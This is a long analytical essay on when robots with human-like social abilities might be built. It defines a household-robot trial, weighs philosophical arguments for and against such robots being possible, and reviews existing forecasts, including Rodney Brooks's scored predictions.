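# When robots with human-like social abilities could be built, and how funding and deliberate delay change the date

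## Defining the robot whose arrival is being forecast

A social robot is a physical robot whose work depends on understanding people and responding to them by speech, gesture, expression or action. PARO, a therapeutic robot in the shape of a baby seal, moves its head at the sound of its name and cries for petting. Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall from SoftBank Robotics, recognises faces and talks with customers; Scientific American's *Social Robots Play Nicely with Others* counted about 15,000 Peppers in the late 2010s, in hotels, airports, shops and fast-food restaurants. Neither machine would pass for a socially competent person. The date when a robot will deal with people as such a person does depends heavily on exactly what the robot has to do, and so does whether more money or a deliberate slowdown would change that date. People who argue about the date often don't specify what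 the robot has to do.

The engineering standards do not define a robot with human-like social abilities. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable multipurpose arm with three or more axes, used for automation in industry, and where people are concerned it mainly has to avoid hitting them. A service robot does useful tasks for people, such as cooking, cleaning or giving directions, and may do so without understanding them. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), still has no entry for a social robot.

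Unlike a social robot, a chatbot has no body. *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* (2026) notes that reasoning well about a social situation does not by itself give a machine physical presence or expressive behaviour. The paper describes software that turns a model's reasoning into speech, facial expressions and upper-body gestures on a humanoid. Popular chatbot leaderboards test skills that barely overlap with a social robot's needs, according to *How Should I Pick a Foundation Model for My Robot?* (2026). Even SOTOPIA, a test of social skill, uses only text and doesn't require answers in real time. RoboArena compares real robots, but on whether they handle objects successfully.

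### What social ability consists of

Walter's two "tortoises", built in the late 1940s, were among the earliest robots that looked social, though they did not interact with people. They carried headlamps and steered towards light, so they seemed to dance around each other. *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) counts them only as precursors because they neither communicated explicitly nor recognised each other. The survey quotes a stricter definition by Dautenhahn and Billard, under which social robots belong to a mixed group of robots or humans, recognise one another, interpret the world through their own experience, communicate explicitly and learn from each other.

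Breazeal graded robots by how much social understanding underlies their behaviour. A "socially evocative" robot relies on people's readiness to treat it as alive, as PARO largely does. A "social interface" robot uses human-like cues but has only a shallow model of people. A "socially receptive" robot learns from people, for instance by imitation, but does not start interactions. A "sociable" robot seeks people out to satisfy its own aims, and needs a deep model of social thinking. Fong and colleagues list seven "human social" characteristics: expressing or perceiving emotions, using high-level dialogue, modelling other agents, maintaining relationships, using natural cues such as gaze and gesture, having a distinctive personality, and possibly learning new social skills.

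Fong and colleagues also distinguished robots designed to reproduce the workings of social intelligence from robots that only have to appear socially intelligent. A forecast about how robots behave covers both kinds. Whether a robot "truly understands" people is a separate question, and probably nobody could judge whether a forecast about it had come true.

In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) divide social ability into four layers: inference (what a person is thinking or feeling), prediction (what the person will probably do next), intervention (how and when the robot should act on this) and social appearance (what its looks and manner lead people to expect). Suppose a father comes home, drops his bag and does not answer his daughter. The robot has to infer that he is upset, predict that he will snap if anyone mentions the unpaid bill, and save its reminder until after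 dinner. If it is adult-sized and speaks like an adult, the family will expect this tact and quickly lose trust when it fails. Intervention need not involve words. Liu and colleagues describe a humanoid that holds back the next plate when it sees that its partner is still busy with one.

Between them these accounts name six abilities that a forecaster can look for.

- Reading signals: *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) tests, on real café encounters, whether a robot can use the small cues that precede an interaction to decide when to call on a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text and produces text or commands).
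- Taking turns: people who had lived or worked with Pepper for between eight months and more than three years were disappointed that it could not get beyond single question-and-answer exchanges, as Henschel, Laban and Cross (2021), in *What Makes a Robot Social?*, report.
- Inferring beliefs, wants and feelings, which psychologists call theory of mind.
- Following norms, which change with the place, the culture and each person's role.
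- Expressing itself legibly, by voice, face, posture or the timing of a movement.
- Keeping up a relationship. A museum guide can treat every visitor alike, whereas a robot that becomes part of someone's life has to treat that person as a distinct individual.

Norms may be the hardest of these to define for a test. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (Thompson, Candon and Vázquez, 2025) examined 58 robotics papers that relied on the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. Two of those four defined it only by the positions, speeds or angles of approach of nearby people and robots.

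### Four targets

"Human-like social abilities" can mean at least four robots, here in rising order of what they demand.

The least demanding definition requires only a robot that can hold a good face-to-face conversation with one person. It needs a voice, some means of expression and a sense of timing, but it doesn't have to remember anything afterwards or deal with two people who want different things.

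The next target is a household robot that lives with several people for a month without remote help, and whose social conduct judges find acceptable as often as a competent human helper's. Living with several people means the robot has to deal with quarrels, confidences, and children and parents who tell it different things. The trial lasts a month because a robot's initial appeal wears off. Henschel and colleagues describe this novelty effect as a common problem, with long-term studies often finding that people engage less with a robot over time.

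A robot that does the work of a trained care worker needs physical skill as well as social ability. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Social human-robot interaction (sHRI) of human-care service robots*, call for better social interaction and more stable handling of people and everyday objects. The two are hard to separate in care. For example, washing someone who is in pain and embarrassed takes social judgment about how firmly to grip and when to pause.

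The last target is a robot that people cannot tell from a person. This requires more than social presence, which *Development and validation of a robot social presence measurement dimension scale* defines as evoking the same or similar feelings as a real human does. A plainly mechanical robot might have social presence, but passing for human would also take convincing skin, gait and eyes, and makers have reasons not to try. According to Liu and colleagues, the dead gaze of the hyper-realistic Geminoid HI-1 repelled people, Sophia's expressive face led the public to credit simple scripts with high intelligence, and the backlash pushed the industry towards stylised designs. A robot that passes for human could therefore arrive very late, or never, for reasons that have little to do with social ability.

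The household target is the most useful of the four to forecast because it is hard enough to count as "human-like", and its date does not depend on when robots will have artificial skin or be able to lift a patient out of a bath.

### Three milestones

A target still has several possible dates, depending on whether arrival means a laboratory demonstration, a product or common use. A laboratory demonstration means that the robot works repeatedly under test, in a laboratory or in trial homes. A product means that people can buy the robot and it works. Common use means that many households have one, and a forecaster has to put a number on "many", such as one household in ten in a large country.

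Years can separate these milestones. Rivière and Denain reviewed the state of robotics for the research institute Epoch AI in 2026. They warn that a robot that performs a task well in a demonstration may be unreliable in deployment, and they found that robots for most household tasks were not yet in commercial use. A robot that reaches the market can also fail to spread. Jibo, a family robot introduced in 2014 and designed to form social relationships with its owners, was one of the first social robots for private buyers. The company had announced layoffs by 2017, sold its assets in 2018 and told owners in 2019 that it would soon shut down the servers.

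Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on every fact about the technology. Both expect a robot that converses well with one person to be on sale in 2029. For the household target, they expect a laboratory demonstration in 2036, a product in 2041 and common use in 2056. (These dates are invented for illustration.) A journalist asks when robots will have human-like social abilities. Ana, thinking of the conversational robot, says 2029, and Ben, thinking of ordinary family life, says 2056. Their answers are 27 years apart only because they interpreted the question differently, so no new evidence about the technology could reconcile them.

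Real forecasts vary in the same way. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected Tesla's humanoid to be available to US consumers in May 2029, a "reliable and general household robot" to be developed by August 2032, and a robot that can change a baby's nappy to be on sale by July 2041. The groups of forecasters were small and not identical, so the gaps between these dates are rough. But the three questions cover different machines and different milestones, and none depends on how the robot treats people. The prediction-market question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* doesn't depend on this either. It concerns chores, and in December 2025 it stood at 49% for "before 2030".

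Small changes in how a milestone is worded can change its forecast date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that all occupations could be fully automated. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines the two milestones almost identically, except that one refers to tasks and the other to occupations. That difference can't justify a 69-year gap, so part of the gap presumably comes from inconsistency in how people answer. Even so, a report that quotes only one of the dates is choosing one definition over the other.

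### A question that could be settled

Loose wording also tends to push forecasts in one direction. On the question of whether a general-purpose robot that learns from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, Metaculus showed 74% in July 2026, and its page lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a "yes" more likely. That makes sense, since the vaguer the terms, the more machines can satisfy them. A question on the household target therefore needs to be long:

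> Will a robot model pass this trial before 1 January of year Y? Twenty households that the maker did not choose, each with at least three residents, host one robot each for 30 consecutive days. For another 30 days, an experienced live-in human helper does the same light duties in each home: fetching things, finding people, passing on messages, giving reminders and receiving visitors. During the robot's stay, nobody outside the household controls its movements, chooses its words or actions, advises it, or adjusts it separately from the robots in the other households. People with no tie to the maker randomly select 50 moments from the recordings of each stay, half of them from the last ten days, when a resident addressed the robot or human helper or needed something from them. Two independent judges and one resident who was present rate each moment acceptable or unacceptable by the standard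 they would apply to a human helper, and the majority decides. The answer is yes if the robots' share of acceptable moments is at most five percentage points below the human helpers' share, and the robots commit no more grave breaches, such as injuring someone or betraying a confidence, than the human helpers do.

Each term in the definition excludes a weaker machine. A talking device on a shelf that swivels to face the speaker could arguably count as a robot, since ISO's definition requires only locomotion, manipulation or positioning, but the duties rule it out. With one resident instead of three, the trial would be closer to a long conversation. If the maker chose the homes, it could pick tidy ones with patient owners, whereas *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) points out that real homes are chaotic and may contain children, pets and many breakable things.

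The ban on remote operation needs the most careful wording. Robotics researchers have long used "Wizard-of-Oz" set-ups, in which a hidden person acts as the robot's intelligence, and *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (2026) lists them among the field's traditional methods. In February 2026 Fortune's *Home robots* page described a $20,000 humanoid that unloads the dishwasher and waters the plants "but it still needs help". ISO's definition of teleoperation is too narrow for this ban because it covers only real-time control of a robot's motion from a remote site. Someone in a distant office who typed the robot's replies would not be controlling its motion, so the ban also covers choosing the robot's words and advising it.

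The phrase "without human intervention" has the opposite weakness, because a robot can comply by doing nothing. ISO's example of a robot in autonomous mode is a service robot waiting for a command. A robot that stood silently in the hall for a month would offend hardly anyone, so the sample consists of moments that called for a response, and judges can mark silence as unacceptable.

The result also depends on who judges the robot. Residents know that a joke which is normal in their family would be an insult next door, but they may grow fond of the robot. Outsiders are less fond of it but know less about the household. Either group may forgive a small, cute robot for something they would resent in a person, and some designers count on this. Henschel and colleagues note that the makers of MiRo gave it an animal's form partly to limit disappointment with its social capabilities. The robot must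 therefore be held to the same standard as a human helper. A fixed pass mark such as 90% would be simpler, but it would ignore how often good human helpers make mistakes.

"As often as" means little without a sample size. Twenty homes with 50 moments each give 1,000 ratings for the robot and 1,000 for the human helpers. Suppose the helpers' conduct is acceptable 95% of the time and the robot's 87%. The standard error of the measured difference is √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 1,000], or about 1.3 percentage points, so a robot eight points worse than the helpers would fall within the five-point margin in about one trial in a hundred. With five homes and ten moments each, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the same robot would pass about three times in ten. Both figures treat the moments as independent, but moments from one home resemble each other, so the true error is larger. This is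 a reason to add homes before adding moments per home. Grave breaches have a separate rule because one betrayed confidence in a thousand exchanges would barely change the average.

Prototypes can pass the test as written, so the question is about when a laboratory could demonstrate such a robot. If the testers had to buy the twenty robots on the open market, it would be about when the robot goes on sale. To date common use, the question would also have to count the households that own one. Sales figures alone can mislead. In October 2025, the forecast for Metaculus's *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, which is far below one for every hundred households worldwide.

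A question this strict will tend to give a date somewhat later than when a good enough robot first exists. The trial is expensive, and the answer stays "no" until somebody wants to run it and does.

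## Testing whether anything rules such a robot out

If no machine could ever pass the household trial, every forecast that names a year for it would be wrong. People who think a machine could pass mostly rely on some form of the no-barrier argument, in which a machine with human-like social abilities can be built because no known physical law forbids it. The parts of this argument come from physicists, a philosopher and a roboticist, who were mostly writing about intelligence in general. Applied to the household target, the argument runs as follows.

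1. People are physical systems, and some of them deal with others in a socially competent way.
2. No known law of physics prevents an artificial system from doing the same.
3. Whatever the laws of nature do not forbid, people can achieve if they have the right knowledge.
4. So people can build a robot that meets the household target, if they have the right knowledge.
5. People will acquire that knowledge and use it, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them.
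6. So, unless one of those things happens, somebody will eventually build the robot.

### Where the steps come from

The appeal to people is the strongest part of the argument. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, called human beings an "existence proof" of the possibility of intelligent entities. This applies particularly well to the household target, because the standard is the conduct of a human helper, a physical system that runs on about 100 watts. There is no similar natural evidence that a robot could meet a standard beyond human conduct, such as never offending anybody.

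Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, also argued from the timing of evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago, so more than 99% of the history of life came before those predecessors. He concluded that sensing and moving about in a changing world are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can do this. Evolution isn't directed toward language, so the time it took is weak evidence of how hard language is for engineers. Language models have since learned to converse without a body, although Brooks recommended starting with sensing and movement. But a household robot needs a body as well as language, and his dates are at least a reason not to treat the body as a detail that engineers can add later.

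The best-known statement on whether physical law limits machine intelligence is in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than human brains do. Their claim is about computation, but a social robot also has to notice a raised eyebrow, turn its head in time and carry a cup past a toddler. The article does not discuss robots that live with people, and it gives no date.

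In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) argues that any task the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable. If some obstacle would defeat people whatever they learned, a true statement that it exists would itself be a law of nature, so the laws would forbid the task after all. Deutsch calls any other obstacle "parochial", meaning that people lack the knowledge or the wealth. He also argues that robots with human-like hands could perform every task that people can, since a programmer could presumably translate any instructions for human engineers into instructions for robots. But that argument applies only to things that somebody could tell an engineer how to build, and it can't show that a socially competent robot is one of them.

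The Fallible Pieces blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* concedes that Deutsch's principle can look like the tautology that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. The principle does have some content, because it rules out anything being both permitted by nature and forever out of reach. But it gives no indication of how long the knowledge will take to find.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that human-level AI not only can be built but will arrive "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. After he gave the argument as a talk, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) took the qualification to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading the conclusion is empty, because anything that stopped the machine from arriving would count as a defeater. The published definition is narrower. A defeater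 prevents people or machines from using a capacity they already have to create intelligent systems, and Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. If people never become able to build such a machine, that doesn't count as a defeater, and Chalmers is wrong.

A moratorium (a ban for a stated period or until stated conditions are met) would therefore count as a defeater. The no-barrier argument leaves open whether anyone will impose one and whether it would work. Prinz (2013) notes in a reply to Chalmers that the likelihood of the outcome depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity, so his argument doesn't settle what would happen if nobody paid for the work.

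Chalmers supports his first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it closely, and that an emulation would behave intelligently. Lucas and Penrose objected that human thought goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Chalmers replies that if the brain relies on some non-algorithmic physical process, engineers could build machines that use the same process. Searle and Block held that a machine might behave as a person does and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour, as the household trial does. He sees little evidence that something non-physical might steer the brain, but he doesn't regard the question as entirely settled.

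### Possible, buildable, affordable, near

The numbered argument slides from "no barrier is known" to the stronger claim "there is no barrier" between its second and third steps. *Constructor Theory* points out that existing laws can rule a task out, but in the usual way of doing physics they can't show that it is possible until somebody has designed something that performs it. People once argued about whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible, and Deutsch thinks such disputes have so far reflected the participants' intuitions more than any fundamental theory.

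Human beings show that the laws of physics, including any not yet discovered, permit at least one kind of socially competent object made from naturally occurring materials. To forbid the robot, an undiscovered law would have to tie social competence to living tissue, or to birth and a human childhood. Nobody has proposed a well-supported law of this kind. It seems reasonable to treat the physical possibility of the robot as close to certain, though not proved.

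The existence of human helpers is very little guide to what engineers can do, since evolution took billions of years to produce a human and raising one takes about twenty more. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch wrote that artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human thinking) "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object. He also wrote that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades. *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, similarly records his view that such machines are inevitable but very hard to build, with no sign that they are imminent. His 2012 assessment came before today's language models and is no guide to how much work remains.

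Cost is a separate matter from whether physics permits something. *Constructor Theory* describes how a near-ideal machine might turn hydrogen into gold with a particle accelerator. Physics permits this, but it has not replaced gold mining. Suppose that a laboratory builds twenty household robots that pass the trial, and that each costs £3 million and depends on a room full of computers. The laboratory would have shown that such a robot can be built, but hardly any household could buy one.

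Deutsch's principle doesn't tell us when such a robot could be built, because it takes the necessary knowledge as given, and finding that knowledge is most of the work. The wording in his book, which Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* quotes, does apply to any change "in a given time with given resources". Building the household robot within ten years for £10 billion is therefore either forbidden or, given the right knowledge, achievable. But a team that received the finished design tomorrow might need three years, while a team that had to discover the design might need thirty.

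### Is learning from people intractable?

Some critics accept that the robot is physically possible but argue that it can't be made in the usual way, by training a system on examples of human behaviour. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have formally proved that creating human-like cognition in this way is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could solve a large case. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the proof in roughly these steps.

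1. Treat human behaviour as a collection of pairs, each made up of a situation and something that a person did in it. An engineer may draw as many pairs as she likes and must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as people do.
2. Set the bar very low. If 5 of 100 available responses would be human-like in some situation, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.
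3. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that is also zero or one, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which, and earlier work had shown it to be intractable.
4. Suppose that the engineer had a fast method for finding her program. Give the method the puzzle's strings as though they were situations, and the labels as though they were behaviours. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find one that beats chance on fresh examples. If none exists, it can't. Running the method would therefore solve the puzzle.
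5. No fast method solves the puzzle, so no fast method finds the engineer's program.

If this argument were sound, it would count strongly against the household target, which requires a robot to behave much like a human helper, not just slightly better than chance. Bigger computers would not help much, because the difficulty would grow faster than computing power.

The problem is in the fourth step. The proof requires a method for learning human behaviour to work on any data that a computer can generate quickly, but such a method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that arbitrary data can include the output of cryptographic functions that nobody can learn to predict, and that van Rooij and colleagues did not show that people's responses to situations are like this.

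He also replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, and the mathematics still holds. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks do. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out almost any procedure, so human behaviour must contain some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because working memory is small. When they use pen and paper, the written steps make the procedure easier to learn. Some human output really is unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key. That matters little here, because a household robot doesn't have to guess the residents' passwords, which a human helper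 couldn't do either.

Any repair would also have to deal with the design of the learning system. Engineers build in assumptions that suit the data, as they did with the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet. A report of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024) states the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and choosing a design means making such assumptions. A precedent is Blum and Rivest's 1992 result, recounted in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), that deciding whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. Engineers still train much larger networks, because their result concerns the worst case, which engineers rarely meet.

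Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, and nobody else has proved it. The theorem barely changes the forecast, though it is a reminder that a good program might exist and still be very hard to find.

Van Rooij also makes a criticism that doesn't depend on the proof. In a talk abstract on the MathPsych site, she calls any AI systems created in the short run "at best decoys", which distort our picture of human thinking. This is a serious objection to using such systems to understand the mind, but it matters less for forecasting how robots will behave.

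### Conversation as a system that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also believe that people are wholly physical, but they conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A computer runs algorithms, an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and in their view nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system. Such a system evolves, is never in equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. Human beings are complex systems, as conversation shows. Each remark can change what the speakers are talking about and what they want from each other, so past conversations are an unreliable guide to future ones.

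The formal version uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, who writes on the foundations of economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. A player who wins half the rounds loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If each player starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 52 pence.

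A robot could go wrong in a similar way if it learned what suits families on average and was then placed with one family that has its own history. The usual mathematical guarantee in machine learning holds only if the training examples and the situations where the system is used come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that situations in human life never come from a fixed distribution.

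This argument has problems. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so their argument must rest on complexity, not on non-ergodicity alone. They also show only that machine learning loses a guarantee, and a human helper who starts work with an unfamiliar family has no guarantee either. She manages by noticing when something has gone wrong and adjusting, without a mathematical model of the household. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such processes. They accept that brains have this ability, and evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything.

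Landgrebe and Smith also answer the physical version of the no-barrier argument, which holds that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system and therefore a brain. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says he proved the general principle in the 1980s. Landgrebe and Smith call it a conjecture about physics. They also make the more practical point that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure that, which is a good reason not to expect household robots to come from particle-by-particle copies of human helpers, but few robot makers are trying to build them that way.

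They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow a single course of events and could not predict an open environment. But the household trial doesn't require predicting what a family will do. A human helper who can't foresee a quarrel can still behave well when it starts, so a machine that only reproduced such a helper would pass.

Landgrebe and Smith grant that a brain may be simulable in principle, and say this is compatible with their thesis. So they dispute only whether people could ever build the robot, not whether it is physically possible. The performance of language models is relevant evidence on that question. Landgrebe and Smith count these as partial models of a complex system, and give mostly correct syntax as an example of what they capture. That seems to understate their abilities. A program that had mastered only syntax would produce grammatical nonsense, whereas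 current language models can follow a conversation through changes of subject, pick up a hint and explain a joke. If shifting contexts and intentions put dialogue beyond any obtainable model, it is hard to see why partial models should be able to do these things.

Landgrebe and Smith respond to the models' rising test scores by questioning the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known programming benchmark after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and signs that several developers' models had been trained on some of the answers. Leading models scored roughly 23% on a newer benchmark built with unpublished code when it was released, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the old one, though the newer tasks were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith argue that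 a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers measures how persuasive the answers are to typical users.

These criticisms of the tests are fair, but most of them concern programming and expert knowledge, and persuading typical users is itself a kind of social skill. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that the ability is missing, and that models still make measurable, though smaller, gains on tests that resist leaked answers. They expect machines to keep falling short on tests whose material is constantly renewed and was absent from training, a prediction that could be proved wrong. The household trial is close to such a test, because the maker doesn't choose the families and nobody knows in advance which moments the judges will see.

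### Knowledge that comes from living in a society

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more specific doubt in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He saw no way to give what he calls collective tacit knowledge to a machine that doesn't take part in society. This is one of several kinds of knowledge that people can't easily put into words. It belongs to the society, and individuals acquire it and keep it up to date by taking part. A machine can balance a bicycle, which depends on the body, but riding one through traffic depends on conventions about who gives way and what a driver's glance means. These conventions differ between countries and change over time.

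In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he concluded that no computer will be fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding version of Turing's test (a conversation in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person), unless it is fully embedded in human society. He didn't think gradual improvements to the techniques of the time would achieve that embedding.

Language models challenge the claim about fluency, because they write fluent prose in many languages without having had a childhood, a job or a neighbour. Collins could answer that text is a product of society, so a model trained on a huge amount of it has been immersed in society at second hand. His own research supports that answer. He spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their experiments, and learned to discuss the subject well enough that specialists who read his written answers could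 not reliably tell him from one of their own. If talk alone can teach an outsider that much, text may teach a machine a good deal. Whether or not that answer is right, it is now hard to maintain that a machine must live among people before it can converse.

The objection is stronger inside a home. No training text records that one family never mentions the eldest son's exam, or that "fine" from the grandmother means the opposite. General manners also keep changing after a model's training ends. A robot would have to learn such things in the home, from corrections and awkward silences, and keep track of them for several people at once. A human helper from another country faces the same task and usually copes within weeks, so the task is not hopeless. But the robot would have to keep learning after delivery, and good conversation with strangers is little evidence that it can.

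Collins therefore helps a forecaster more with estimating when such robots could be built than with deciding whether they could be. If robots can get the missing knowledge only by living with people, developers have to put them in homes and wait. They can use a thousand homes at once and copy what one robot learns to the others, but spending more won't make a year of family life pass any faster.

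### What possibility adds to a date

The chance that somebody builds the robot by a given year is the product of two others:

P(built by a year) = P(possible) × P(built by then, if possible)

Suppose Ana, one of the two forecasters from the previous section, is 95% sure that the robot is possible. She thinks that, if it is possible, there is a 30% chance that one passes the household trial before 2033, which fits her expectation of a laboratory demonstration in 2036. Her forecast is therefore 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. If a philosophical argument removed all her doubt that the robot is possible, her forecast would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, to 30%. If she instead learned something about robot hands or training data that raised her estimate of the chance of success if the robot is possible from 30% to 40%, her forecast would rise to 38%.

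The sums come out differently for somebody with graver doubts, or for a more distant year.

| P(possible) | Built by then, if possible: 30% | 60% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 47.5% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 57% | 90.3% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% | 95% |

A reader who thinks Landgrebe and Smith are as likely to be right as wrong should care about the no-barrier argument, because accepting it would nearly double her forecast for 2033. It would add more percentage points to her forecast for a date in the next century, when most of the practical obstacles may have gone. Further argument about possibility is nearly useless to someone who is already 95% sure that nothing rules such a robot out and wants a forecast for the next ten or twenty years.

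"Possible" has to keep one meaning throughout, or the same objection will count twice. Here it means that people could build the robot at some time, with some knowledge they could acquire. The claim that nobody can ever obtain the necessary models lowers the first term. A repaired version of the intractability theorem would mostly lower the second term, because it would rule out the approach that developers now favour but not others, such as emulating a brain. The prospect of a moratorium and Collins's point about time spent among people also lower the second term.

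The formula also shows how much a failure should count. Suppose no robot has passed by 2033. Ana gave this outcome a probability of 0.95 × 0.70 with the robot possible, and 0.05 with the robot impossible. Her new P(possible) is 0.665 / 0.715, or 93%, so she has little reason to change her mind. A bolder forecaster who also began at 95%, but put the second term at 90%, would have to drop to about 66% or admit that she was wrong about how quickly the work would go. Chalmers accepts a similar duty for his own field. He writes that many failed predictions in AI were not obviously unreasonable when people made them, so their failure should change what people believe now.

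## Reading the forecasts already made

Ana gives a 30% chance that a robot passes the household trial before 2033, if such a robot is possible at all. So far, this is only her own opinion. Many other people have forecast dates for robots, and she could compare her estimate with theirs. She first needs to know each forecast's target and milestone, who made it, what that person gains if others believe it, and how accurate the same source's earlier forecasts were.

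Forecasters rarely state what they assume about money and policy, so those assumptions are harder to find out. A probability stated without conditions is an average over all the futures the forecaster thinks possible, including those in which governments restrict the work. Suppose Ana gives a moratorium a 10% chance and thinks it would cut the chance of success before 2033 to 5%. Her overall 30% then implies about 33% without a moratorium, because 0.9 × 0.328 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30. Lowering her 30% to account for the risk of a moratorium would count that risk twice.

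### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued that sensing and movement are the hard part of intelligence, published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel. He has scored them publicly every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that "no earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before then, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Four of the predictions are relevant to robots that live with people.

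- A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.
- A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet: no earlier than 2028.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: no earlier than 2048.
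- A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans as a six-year-old understands them: not before 2050.

In mid-2026 Brooks reviewed the list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He found no laboratory demonstration of the home-navigation robot. He writes that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people around. In January he had noted that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum cleaner navigate indoors impressively but can't handle steps. He declared the prediction about elderly people correct eighteen months early, because nobody had shown a robot that does even one of the tasks repeatedly. He thinks the real date is much further off, partly because the research funding he had expected never came.

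Brooks knows the subject well, since one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He also has an interest in the outcome, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and would lose little if humanoids disappointed their buyers.

### How much the record is worth

All of these "no earlier than" dates have held so far, but such dates are easy to get right. Predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every robot on the list would have produced an equally clean record while giving no useful information. Brooks partly admits this about his Mars predictions. He now calls them "wildly optimistic", but expects to mark them "not wrong" because he worded them as "no earlier than".

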